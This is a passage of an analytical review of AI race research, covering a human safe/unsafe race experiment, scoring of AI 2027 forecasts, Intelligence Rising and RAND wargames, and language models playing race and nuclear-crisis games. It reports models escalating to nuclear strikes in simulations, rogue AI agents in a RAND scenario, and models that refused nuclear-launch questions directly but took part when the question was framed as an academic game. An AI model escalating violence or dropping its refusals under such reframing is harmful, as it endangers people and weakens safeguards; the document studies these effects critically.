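Modelers can test some strategic assumptions against past technology races. For example, many race models assume that more competition means more speed. But Fernández Domingos and Han cite economic research that found an inverted U, in which competition stimulates innovation up to a point and then discourages it.

The safe–unsafe race game also lets each company see its rival's exact progress. Real rivals have been badly wrong about this. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, when it had only a few. During the Second World War, American scientists built the atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. By late 1944, their government had good evidence that Germany was not close to having a bomb, but the work continued. A model in which beating the rival is the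 only reason to race can't explain why it continued.

Comparing a model with past technology races is a good way to find what it lacks. It is much less useful for setting the model's numbers, because there have been few such races and the modeller chooses which ones to compare. Unlike the atomic bomb, AI may also help to design its successor.

### The race game with real people

Race models also rest on assumptions about behaviour, which are easier to test. In May 2024 Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their hypotheses before collecting any data, so they couldn't adjust them afterwards. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They also expected a person's general attitude to risk to predict how often that person played unsafely.

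Of the 471 people recruited through the website Prolific, 340 completed the experiment, and the main statistical analysis covers 338. Each participant first chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70. This choice measured their attitude to risk. They then played the race against a randomly assigned partner. After every round, they saw both players' moves, earnings, steps and accumulated risk.

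The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, people played unsafe 55.8% of the time at a maximum risk of 60% and 56.4% at 90%. People who had picked the riskier gambles were slightly more careful in the race, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

In the 10% condition, which the researchers added later, people played unsafe 64% of the time. In a simple comparison, this is significantly higher than in the other two conditions. But 69% of the volunteers in the 10% condition were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% condition. After adjusting for age, sex, nationality, attitude to risk and partners' influence on each other, the difference is no longer statistically significant. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that what happened earlier in the race explains play better than the risk level does. But the difference is not significant even when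 their analysis leaves out earlier moves. It is therefore uncertain whether the level of risk affected play.

### What the players responded to

After finding no support for either hypothesis, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to copy their rival's last move. In one version of the analysis, a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by 2.3, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. Because players were paired at random, this pattern is hard to explain unless at least some of them were reacting to their rivals.

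The size of the effect is less certain. The supplement includes another analysis, of the type the researchers had registered, that allows each pair its own general level of recklessness. In that analysis, the effect of the rival's last move is less than half as large as in the comparable main analysis and falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* takes its title from a second pattern, for which the evidence is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead cut a player's odds of playing unsafe by about a quarter. If position had no effect, a result at least that strong would occur by chance about one time in twenty, or about one time in nine when the analysis leaves out players' first moves. The pattern reversed after a player's own unsafe move, when leaders were slightly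 more likely than laggards to play unsafe again.

Habit and position are hard to separate, because a player usually gets ahead by playing unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han say that their results are associations and don't isolate the effect of one move on the next, and they label these findings exploratory. Researchers who look through many patterns will find some that are due to chance, so the effect of falling behind needs to be tested in a new experiment, registered in advance. The effect has some outside support, since earlier experiments with contests found that people often take more risks when they are unlikely to win.

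### A model fitted after the event

Fernández Domingos and Han then built an evolutionary model to explain what they had seen. It has four strategies:

| Strategy | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Always Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Conditionally Safe | Safe | Copies the rival's last move |
| Conditionally Antisocial Safe | Unsafe | Copies the rival's last move |

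When players strongly prefer strategies that earn more, Always Unsafe does best at a maximum risk of 10%, Conditionally Antisocial Safe at 60% and Conditionally Safe at 90%. This version of the model fails badly at 90%. A population of Conditionally Safe players would never play unsafe, because nobody would start, but the volunteers played unsafe more than half the time.

To match the data, the researchers had to make the players much less sensitive to payoffs. They set β, which measures that sensitivity, to 0.01, and gave players a 5% chance of switching strategy at random. At that β, a player who compares strategies and sees one that earns 50 units more will copy it only 62% of the time. Players who picked among the four strategies at random would play unsafe half the time. The observed averages were between 56% and 64%, so this much noise already puts the model's predictions near the data.

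A match like this is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. A match supports a model to the extent that it would have been unlikely if the model were wrong. Fernández Domingos and Han chose the strategies after seeing how people played, and then chose β to bring the model's output close to three observed numbers. If the volunteers had played differently, they could have chosen other strategies and another β, so the model was likely to match whether or not it was right.

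The 10% condition was closer to a real test because the researchers added it to check a prediction that could have failed. But almost any theory would predict more unsafe play when the danger is small, and the change in volunteers makes the result hard to interpret. A better test would be to fix the four strategies and β now and publish the model's prediction for a maximum risk of 30% before recruiting new players.

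### From £2 to an AI company

The prize of 100 units was worth £2. A volunteer who always played unsafe against a safe rival could expect about 97p when the maximum risk was 60% and 24p when it was 90%. Many people won't do careful arithmetic for a difference of 73p, but a company with billions at stake can pay someone to do it. So the volunteers' indifference to the level of risk may not carry over to AI companies. But the volunteers could also see their exact risk on the screen, while AI companies have to guess theirs, which could make them respond to it even less.

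Companies and states also differ from volunteers in ways unrelated to money. They have boards, lawyers and factions, they can negotiate with rivals, and they may be risking other people's lives. The 56% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often a laboratory will cut corners. The experiment does weaken one assumption behind many race models, that players who face more danger will reliably be more careful. Anyone who applies that assumption to companies now needs a reason to think that companies behave differently from the volunteers.

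That reason would have to come from studying companies. Researchers could check, for instance, whether laboratories shorten their safety testing in the weeks after a rival releases a new model. Such a study would have its own problems, but it would at least be based on how laboratories behave.

### Scoring the dates in *AI 2027*

A scenario with dates can be tested as the dates arrive. In February 2026 its authors graded the first year in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), and in August Lifland and colleagues updated the grades. Some of the results were:

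| Claim | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| China's government consolidates its AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign by August 2026 |

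The authors turned the numerical predictions into a pace, where 100% means that events are happening as fast as the story predicted. In February the overall pace was about 65%. In the story, AI advances from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly months 21 to 33 after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives months 32 to 51, which moves this advance to between late 2027 and mid-2029.

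The 65% depends on how the authors combined their predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, so they averaged within each category before averaging across categories. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. Their reason for grouping is sensible, and grouping gave a less favorable result than either alternative.

By August the pace was 70–90%. It may have risen partly because they had dropped some older predictions from the count, including the mid-2025 coding scores, which were among the worst misses.

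*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check from that autumn, judged the coding-test prediction more favorably. It credited an Anthropic model with 82% at the end of September and called the prediction remarkably close, only a month late. But it used scores for which the model could make several attempts and submit the best, while the AI 2027 authors used the lower, single-attempt score. A month is also a long delay for a prediction made only four or five months ahead.

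A prediction's score is more informative when compared with other people's predictions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which forecasters also overestimated the score on the coding test, expecting 88% by the end of 2025 when the actual figure was 81%. They underestimated AI companies' revenues by about half, whereas *AI 2027* did not.

### Ahead and behind in the same month

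The later evidence is mixed. According to the February grading, AI would have to succeed at 80% of three-week coding tasks (120 working hours) by the end of 2026 to keep pace with *AI 2027*. The 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues measured in November is for 50% success, which is easier. They also found that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, public models need almost eight more months to reach 120 hours even at 50% success, so they are more than half a year behind. The comparison is rough because METR's tasks have changed and the companies have stronger unreleased models.

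Horizons on real work seem to be shorter still. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March. METR's tasks with checkable answers may also overstate AI's abilities. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

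Yet in the same month, METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the story. Outsiders can't fully check this estimate because, as Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind METR's view that AI caused most of the speed-up.

If the estimate is right, the AI Futures Model failed a test. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that by November AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's figures imply. Lifland and colleagues reported this and looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. They kept the model but selected only the simulated runs that matched METR's estimate. In those runs, the median date for AI that can replace human researchers was February 2027. As with the four-strategy model, the match is not evidence for the model,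 because the forecasters selected for it. They also made several simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates in the second half of 2027 or in 2028.

### From good early scores to the strategic story

Suppose a reader gives fast technical progress a 30% chance. The reader also thinks that if progress is fast, there is a 40% chance that governments race and lose control of AI, as in the story's darker ending, and that this won't happen otherwise. The whole story then has a 12% chance. If good early scores raise the reader's confidence in fast progress to 60%, its chance doubles to 24%. But even certainty about fast progress would raise it only to 40%, because revenues and coding scores are no evidence about what governments will do. A story in which the same technology leads to a treaty would have scored the same for 2025.

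Grading by pace can hide a departure from the story, because it assumes that the world is following the story's path and measures only how fast. If the Chinese government hasn't consolidated its AI projects by the predicted date, it may do so later or never, and a percentage can't distinguish the two. This consolidation was one of the first strategic predictions in *AI 2027* to reach its date, and Lifland and colleagues call that part of the story "more of a miss". The narrow lead also matters for strategy, because a company that is six months ahead can pause briefly with less risk of being overtaken than one that is a month ahead.

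*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, has a similar record. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of its major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade, and according to the scorecard this error damages the essay's geopolitical argument. The scorecard also states what evidence would reverse each verdict. Scenario writers could do the same for their strategic claims, for example by naming the date by which a government should have taken control of a laboratory if their scenario is right.

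## What can be learned from games played by people?

A role-playing game can show how people react when they play a government whose rival is about to build superintelligence. *Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) argues that players who want to win, and who have to live with the results of their earlier moves, behave more realistically than survey respondents. But the designers invent the world of the game, so the outcome depends on them as well as the players.

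### How Intelligence Rising works

A game of Intelligence Rising takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*. It goes roughly like this:

1. The players form teams, usually of two or three people. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies.
2. The facilitator explains the rules. Each team has a budget, scores for military, diplomatic and cyber power, and conditions for victory. A chart called a technology tree shows which AI advances depend on which others. At the top is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.
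3. In each turn, which represents two years, the teams negotiate and then commit to their moves at the same time. A team divides its research effort among projects and chooses up to two other actions, which it describes in its own words and may keep secret.
4. The facilitator decides what happens, using the scores, some dice and a good deal of judgement, and tells the players the result.
5. If a team deploys radically transformative AI, a dice roll settles whether it is safe.
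6. Afterwards the players and the facilitator talk about what happened.

### How memories became twelve patterns

The three facilitators who ran the 43 games had also helped design them. They filled in a report form after only 17 of the games, ranking eleven themes that the team had chosen in advance, including espionage, military threats and competition for talent. For the study, each facilitator reread their own forms and listed the storylines they remembered. A colleague who had not run any of the games then led a session in which the facilitators grouped these notes into twelve clusters.

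Gruetzemacher and colleagues name a game rule connected with most of the clusters, so a reader can roughly separate what the players did from what the game supplied:

| Pattern | Supplied by the rules or the facilitator | Supplied by the players |
|---|---|---|
| Spying and cyberattacks are widespread | A score for cyber power, and secret moves | The choice to spy and deceive |
| Several teams reach transformative AI together | Research rules, and breakthroughs that a facilitator may announce | How much research to aim at it |
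| Technology companies race | Victory conditions, and a design in which companies pull ahead | Leaving safety until late |
| The runner-up attacks the leader | Victory conditions and power scores | The decision to attack |
| Blocs form along national lines | Teams drawn from two countries | Planning together |
| Taiwan comes up but doesn't decide the game | Rulings on what a blockade does | The decision to blockade or invade |
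| Cooperation is hard | A secret question about breaking agreements | The decision to break them |
| Government policy is slow and reactive | New problems whenever AI advances, and only two actions a turn | Unimaginative policies |
| American elections disrupt policy | An election every two turns, decided by dice | How they portray the new president |
| Governments and companies clash over autonomous weapons | Such weapons on the technology tree | The bargains they strike |
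| Teams hoard talent, data and computing power | A score for research capacity | Little beyond following the incentive |
| Cutting chip supplies slows AI but doesn't stop it | Rulings on the effect | The decision to cut them |

Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they built their game so that companies "race ahead" unless governments act early, and report that in most games governments couldn't keep up. This is some evidence that people playing governments rarely act early. The race between companies comes largely from the design, so it isn't evidence about how fast real companies would move.

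The blocs resulted more from the players' choices than from the facilitators' instructions. Those playing China and a Chinese company spent most turns planning at the same table, although nobody had told them to and the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams. But most players came from Europe and North America, so this shows how Westerners imagine Chinese companies. The finding that China can nationalise its companies more easily than the US can is due more to the facilitators, who made American teams pass extra checks to represent opposition in Congress or the courts.

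A Western player's portrayal of China is weak evidence of how careful the real Chinese government would be about AI safety. Players usually portrayed China as at least as careful as the United States, and the facilitators say the games made them more accepting of China "winning" the race, especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. But they also admit that players were less comfortable portraying China, and that even a confident portrayal may be inaccurate.

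The most striking result is that no team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator offered the choice in almost every game and many players cared about AI safety. If this held in 40 games, we could say with 95% confidence that similar players delay in fewer than about 7% of games. Counting only the 17 games with a written record raises that limit to about 16%. But the victory conditions reward deployment, and a team that waits may run out of turns, a constraint real companies don't face.

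### The umpire's share

The three facilitators sometimes ruled differently, for example on how to resolve a nationalisation and how safe an advanced AI system was. In some wargames, a separate group called a white cell makes these decisions so that players have less reason to suspect the facilitator of bias, but its members' opinions can still influence their rulings.

Umpires in military wargames have more evidence to base their rulings on than umpires in Intelligence Rising. In Global 21, a wargame at the US Naval War College with over 700 participants, computer models helped to work out which ships each side could find and track. Officers still had to make many small tactical decisions while the umpires worked out the results, and Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk explain that several analysts had to separate these from the decisions of commanders and their staffs. Anyone analysing Intelligence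 Rising has to separate the two in the same way, and its umpires have no tested model of what happens when a government seizes an AI laboratory.

An umpire can influence players without deciding anything. In Intelligence Rising, for example, after a treaty the facilitator may ask each team in secret whether it will comply or try to defect. Usually at least one defects. Some would have cheated anyway, but the question also reminds every team that cheating is possible, at the moment when it is most tempting.

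### RAND's Infinite Potential games

RAND uses a shorter format with almost no adjudication. In its Infinite Potential series, typically 10 to 16 players spend two hours on a crisis involving advanced AI. RAND has run hundreds of these games, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. The players play senior members of the US National Security Council, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs them on a cyberattack that has taken over vehicles, drones and robots and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who did it. The players discuss what to advise the president. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading worldwide. They advise the president again,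 then look back at their first advice.

A notetaker records which questions the players argue over, which capabilities they wish they had, and which plans they wish someone had written. Analysts then compare the notes from all the runs. In this case they listed seven main capabilities, including secure communications, backup systems for infrastructure and a private channel to Beijing.

Players who didn't know who had attacked them wanted a quick way to find out, because their response depended on the answer. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan, but if it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help at once. They thought the United States could not do both, so a wrong guess in the first week could leave it without a partner it needed in the second.

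The games are limited evidence of how experts would judge a crisis if it happened. Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, not current or former officials. The players also talked to each other, so the four runs are closer to four opinions than to fifty. The second turn was written in advance, so the players' choices in the first could not affect it. The games therefore show which responses the players wanted, but not which would have worked. The players also gave up nothing by asking for more responses, whereas a real government has to choose.

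The games provide no evidence of how likely the crisis is, because RAND chose it. Suppose players convince a government that some capability would prevent $100 billion of damage in a robot insurgency. The capability is worth about $1 billion if the chance of an insurgency is 1%, but about $10 million if the chance is 0.01%. Running the scenario another hundred times would not help the government choose between these figures.

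RAND's wording sometimes blurs the difference between a finding and an opinion. In *Infinite Potential*, a report on seven games about a Chinese influence campaign, players "found" that hostile messages succeed because their audiences already distrust the government and AI companies. No such audience took part in the games, so this was either something the players believed or part of the scenario they were given. RAND's summary of 26 games in five other scenarios is more careful and describes what participants believed would be necessary.

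Changing the players can help show whose opinions a game reflects. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, used the same method with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. If players in Washington, Berlin and Paris all identify the same need, it is less likely to reflect the habits of officials in one capital.

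### Experimental wargaming

Ordinary wargames rarely show what caused an outcome, because the players, the scenario and the umpire's rulings tend to change from one game to the next. In an experimental wargame, researchers randomly assign many groups to versions that differ in one feature. If the groups' behavior differs between versions by more than chance would explain, that feature is the likely cause.

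Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL*, set five requirements for experimental wargames. The organisers must assign players at random, be able to repeat the game exactly, control the feature that changes, record what players do with as little human interpretation as possible, and avoid steering players towards the expected answer. Their game, SIGNAL, has three invented countries with nuclear weapons, and thousands of people have played it. The countries are invented because players given a real one tend to act out what they think it would do. Even so, Reddie and colleagues, who worked on the same game, noticed that players treated the large country at the top of the map as Russia.

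Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, tested whether cyber threats to the systems that control nuclear weapons make leaders more likely to strike first. Their 580 players formed 115 teams, each acting as a national security cabinet. *Wargaming War Games*, a summary from Stanford's research centre CISAC, describes four versions of the game, one of them without the cyber threat. Each team made two moves against a scripted opponent, with no umpire. Fear of cyber vulnerabilities created no immediate incentive to strike first.

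Even 115 teams is a small sample, with about 29 per version. A comparison of two versions will usually detect a difference if 32% of teams make some choice in one and 68% in the other, but it could easily miss a difference between 40% and 60%. So a finding of no effect in a game of this size may rule out only a very large effect.

Organisers could apply the method to AI competition by having half the groups play a version of Intelligence Rising in which companies can inspect each other's research, and half a version in which they can't. The umpire would follow a written table of rulings, and the organisers would decide beforehand what to count, such as whether any company deploys before finishing its safety work. If inspection reduced the share of games in which that happens from 50% to 30%, the organisers would need about 93 groups per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.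 At the rate of 43 games in four years, that would take about 17 years.

RAND's shorter games are a more realistic starting point, since it has already run hundreds of them. Smith and colleagues plan to rerun Robot Insurgency with changes, such as letting players identify the attacker quickly. If RAND assigned that version at random and changed nothing else, it would have an experiment. In the first four runs, the team adjusted the scenario as it went along, which probably improved the discussions but makes the runs harder to compare.

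Reddie and colleagues describe a trade-off between making experimental games easy to analyse, realistic and engaging for players. Every extra option makes a game more realistic but increases the number of groups needed. The simplest games are also the easiest to recruit players for, as the laboratory version of the safe–unsafe race game showed, but researchers disagree about whether ordinary people can stand in for senior officials.

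### Schelling's argument and its limits

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied conflict, thought games could do something analysis can't, because an opponent in a game can do something the analyst would never have thought of. In a 1987 essay quoted in Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling* (2020), he wrote that nobody can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". He accepted that games also motivate people and let them try out ideas they wouldn't yet propose seriously, but he didn't think these benefits made games different in principle from ordinary analysis.

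Intelligence Rising may show how a game can challenge a planner's assumptions. Late in the game, one bloc often led in cyber power while the other led in AI research, so a single theft in the last turn could reverse the race. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call this surprisingly common. The game's scoring makes it possible, so how often it happens in play is weak evidence of how often it would happen in reality. But even one such game gives a planner who assumed the leader would keep its lead a reason to reconsider. The small number of games is a problem only for claims about what usually happens, which make up most of the twelve patterns.

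The way players were recruited weakens both kinds of claim. All five conference games took place at gatherings of effective altruists, many of whom already worry about AI, and the other groups mostly heard of the game by word of mouth. People from one social circle are likely to surprise each other less than strangers would, and their agreement is weaker evidence of what other people would do.

Vivid memories may be the most serious problem, because a good game is designed to be memorable and people tend to overestimate the chance of things they can easily picture. The facilitators write that running the games has significantly increased their concern about a military conflict over AI, but they saw these conflicts in a world whose rules they had written. The players are exposed to the same bias, and one of the game's stated aims is to make them more aware of catastrophic risk. A player may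 leave more frightened without having seen any evidence that the risk is high.

These arguments date back to at least 1964, when Schelling and two RAND colleagues debated the strengths and weaknesses of crisis games in a series of internal papers. One of them, Robert Levine, republished the exchange in 1991 because he thought the issues were still relevant, according to A Horse of Peas' *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007).

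### What a game report should publish

Readers can't replay a game in their heads as they can rework an equation, so they depend on what its organisers release. A useful report would include:

- the scenario, briefings, rules and victory conditions, with every change between runs
- who played, how the organisers found them and who paid
- each team's moves, kept separate from the umpire's rulings and the dice
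- the number of games in which each pattern appeared, and the games that went the other way
- the original notes, with names removed, and how someone turned them into findings.

The last item matters more now that organisers use AI to summarise their notes. RAND did this in *Infinite Potential* for 26 games about economic and social disruption. Its staff reviewed the summaries, but outsiders can't repeat that check without the notes.

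The log of rulings is probably the most useful item and the one organisers are least likely to keep. An entry might record that the American team tried to nationalise Microsoft, that the facilitator expected Congress to resist and asked for a roll of 5 or 6, and that the team rolled a 3. A reader who thinks Congress would have agreed could work out which later events depended on that ruling.

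## What can be learned from games played by language models?

At the pace of past Intelligence Rising games, a proper experiment on inspection would take about 17 years. Language models could play the same number of games in days. They are cheap to run, and an experimenter can restart a game from the same position as often as necessary. Because they read and write ordinary language, they can also make moves that the designer never listed, which the imitators in an evolutionary simulation can't do. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* favours many short games over one expensive game that is "too big to fail". *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a system in which a model, a person or both can handle each stage of a game.

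Using language models as players adds the assumption that what a model writes when told to act as a company or a state shows what that company or state would do. For this to hold, the model has to understand the game, and its choices have to depend on the game rather than its wording. The choices also have to resemble those of people, and those people have to act as an organisation would. Pham and colleagues, who had language models play the safe–unsafe race game in August 2026, designed an audit that covers all of these conditions except the last.

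### An audit before the results

The audit has four levels:

1. **Engine.** Does the program that runs the game apply the rules correctly?
2. **Task understanding.** Can the model recall the rules, keep track of the race and work out the result?
3. **Stability.** Do its choices stay the same when the wording changes but the game doesn't?
4. **Comparison with people.** Do its sequences of moves resemble those of Fernández Domingos and Han's volunteers?

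For the second level, Pham and colleagues wrote 41 short questions, or probes, and collected 685 answers to different versions of them. The examples below come from the five-round race between A and B, not from the audit.

| Skill | Example | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a round's payoff | What does a safe company earn against an unsafe one? | 100% |
| Recalling a rule | How many steps does unsafe development give? | 97.4% |
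| Scoring the end of a race | Who wins, and what does each company keep? | 53.3% |
| Reconstructing the state | How many steps has A taken after these three rounds? | 37.0% |
| Updating the state | A has 3 steps and plays unsafe. How many does it have now? | 22.2% |
| Calculating an average payoff | What is A's payoff on average, given its setback risk? | 16.7% |

The model recalled the rules almost perfectly but usually failed to apply them. Overall accuracy was 52.1% without help and 75.6% when the question included the result of a verified calculation.

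All these scores come from one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The main comparison with people uses seven other models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Larger models are probably much better at this arithmetic, but Pham and colleagues didn't run the probes on these seven, despite their own principle of checking understanding before interpreting behaviour. This omission would matter more if players had to reconstruct the current state of the race from memory, but the prompt includes it. Players still have to judge what a move is worth, though, which was Qwen's weakest skill.

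### The same game in different words

Pham and colleagues tested stability by giving players a card that set out the immediate payoff, progress and risk for each combination of moves. Players could have worked out everything on the card from the rules. Unsafe play rose from 52.0% to 60.8%, although with only 30 races in each condition the true effect could be much smaller. The average payoff hardly changed, so the players didn't use the card to do better. Only 3.3% of first-round choices differed. Most of the difference appeared later, because one changed move alters what both players see in the next round.

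A second test replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and told the game through eight different stories. The model played differently in a story than in a plain abstract version in six comparisons when P meant safe, by up to 34 percentage points, and in none when Q meant safe. A choice that depends on a letter can't be a judgement about risk, but Pham and colleagues treat this result as a warning, because their design didn't fully separate the letters from other differences between runs, and the model failed the comprehension test for this version, with only 12.5% of its state updates correct.

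The way a scenario is presented can even determine whether a model answers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused when asked directly about launching nuclear weapons, but that all nine took part when the decision was a move in an academic game.

The largest effect came from a sentence describing the company's executive. Pham and colleagues wrote six versions, from very cautious to very bold. Replacing the most cautious with the boldest raised unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The number of companies barely changed how often GPT-5.4-nano played unsafe (84% of the time with three companies, 87% with four and 84% with five). The human volunteers' attitude to risk, when measured, had almost no connection with how they played. A modeller who describes a player as "bold" is therefore setting a parameter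 that can strongly affect the results, and should vary it like any other. Some older models responded too little to such descriptions. In one wargame, their play did not differ significantly whether the prompt described the human players they were simulating as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths.

### Seven models and 340 people

The fourth level compares 420 sequences of moves from the seven models with 340 from people. Over the first five rounds, these were the average rates of unsafe play:

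| Players | Unsafe play |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average on this measure is close to the human average, but it got there in a different way. Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each player's next move and measured how much it relied on each piece of information. The rival's last move accounted for 48% of that reliance when the program predicted people's moves, but only 7% when it predicted GPT-5.4-nano's. Hiding players' moves from each other would therefore probably change how people played and hardly affect this model.

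The models' play also varied less than people's. An algorithm sorted the opening five rounds into eleven common patterns, and people produced all eleven. Three patterns covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences, and two covered all of Claude Opus 5's. Sixty games by one model are more like one person playing sixty times than like sixty people, which makes the difference less surprising. The lack of variety is a serious problem for anyone who runs one model a thousand times and treats the spread of results as the range of things companies might do.

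Claude Opus 5 almost always raced when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. It raced 33% of the time on average, which suggests that it rarely raced at 60% either. The evolutionary model, as Pham and colleagues rebuilt it, predicts racing 99.2% of the time at 10%, 98.0% at 60% and 1.9% at 90%. Opus 5 was close to these predictions at the lowest and highest risks. At 60% it was far from them, and the volunteers, who raced a little more than half the time, were closer. So a language model can differ from people without playing as the theory predicts.

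Some games also require a player to be unpredictable. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, so a predictable player loses. The equilibrium is to choose at random in the right proportions. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) finds that language models fail to do this even when they are shown their own past choices. This matters for simulated treaties because an inspector whose visits follow a pattern is easy to evade.

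### Four companies played by their own models

In an open-source simulation from 2026, Claude plays Anthropic, GPT plays OpenAI, Gemini plays Google DeepMind and a DeepSeek model plays DeepSeek. Each turn represents a year. The players exchange short messages, then each choose up to two of seven actions, such as buying computing power, lobbying their government or weakening a competitor. Juries of three models check the moves, adjust the values of the American and Chinese governments and score the companies.

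A company's overall score combines a part calculated by formula with a part that a jury awards for good behaviour. The developers report that the weights on these parts heavily influenced the outcomes. A higher weight on the formula favoured buying computing power and investing capital, while a higher weight on the jury's score favoured honest messages and restraint.

A small invented example shows why. Suppose that buying computing power adds 10 points to the formula part and 2 to the jury's part, while restraint adds 2 and 8. If the formula has weight w, buying is better when

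10w + 2(1 − w) > 2w + 8(1 − w)

which means that w is above about 0.43. At a weight of 0.4 the companies would hold back, and at 0.5 they would race. Neither outcome would be a discovery about Anthropic or OpenAI. How much real companies care about growth compared with good behaviour is exactly what a reader would want to learn, and in this simulation the developers supply it.

Other results have similar problems. Claude improved its score more than any other player, but the juries include Claude, GPT and Gemini and not DeepSeek's model, so the judges may favour answers like their own. Players always told the truth about their actions, which removes one of the main obstacles to an agreement. The developers also saw blocs form along national lines, as in Intelligence Rising, but their rules tie each company's values to those of its government. The models' training data may also have included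 descriptions of Intelligence Rising.

One reader asked whether anything could show that the simulated behaviour was reasonable. The developers had run a few dozen three-year games and called their findings preliminary. An easy first test would be to have Claude play OpenAI and GPT play Anthropic. If the results depended on which model was playing rather than which company it played, the simulation would be measuring the models. Backtesting is harder here than it was for METR's trend lines, because if the game started in 2023 and the models made the same choices as the real companies, they might only be repeating news from their training data.

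### When a language model is the umpire

The simulation's juries have to enforce resource limits. The first judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, struggled with the arithmetic, and newer models fixed this. But an ordinary program can do the arithmetic, as in Pham and colleagues' version of the race game. Organisers need an umpire for questions that have no formula, such as whether Congress would let the president nationalise Microsoft. Newer models may give more fluent rulings on such questions, but nobody has data showing that the rulings are better.

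Using a jury of models instead of a single judge doesn't necessarily reduce errors. If three judges each make a mistake 20% of the time, independently of each other, the majority is wrong in 10.4% of cases. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong in 20% of cases. For models that learned from much the same text, the majority's error rate is likely to be somewhere in between.

One advantage of language models over human umpires is that organisers can test their rulings. A human facilitator rules once, but organisers can submit the same move to a model a hundred times, reword it, or give it to a different model, and publish how often the ruling changes. If Congress blocks the nationalisation in 55 of 100 rulings, readers know that everything afterwards depended on something close to a coin flip. Designers of human-run and model-run games can also learn from each other. For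 example, *Thumb on the scale* (2026) applies the adjudication practices of traditional wargames to AI judges.

### Does escalation come from the model, the prompt or the scenario?

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five language models play rival nations. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, arms races were common, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons.

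In February 2026 Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, published a more elaborate version in *AI Arms and Influence*. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash took turns leading two invented nuclear powers. As Payne (2026) explains in *Shall we play a game?*, the models announced their intentions before acting, so they could bluff, and they remembered occasions when the enemy had shocked them. They wrote about 760,000 words of reasoning.

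Most of the games turned nuclear, though accounts of the rate differ. League and Dawson give 95% for the use of tactical (battlefield) weapons, while Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gives about 75%. No model chose any of the eight options for giving ground, and opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear threats. But at least some of the violence depended on deadlines, because GPT-5.2 played passively until it faced one and then played ruthlessly. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) adds that the scenarios were extreme, often involving the threat of a first strike or annihilation.

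League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected the same result and didn't get it. In their game, Red and Blue are nuclear powers with an old border dispute. They played three versions:

| Version | What changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; both sides set their own aims | No war, though there were nuclear demonstrations |
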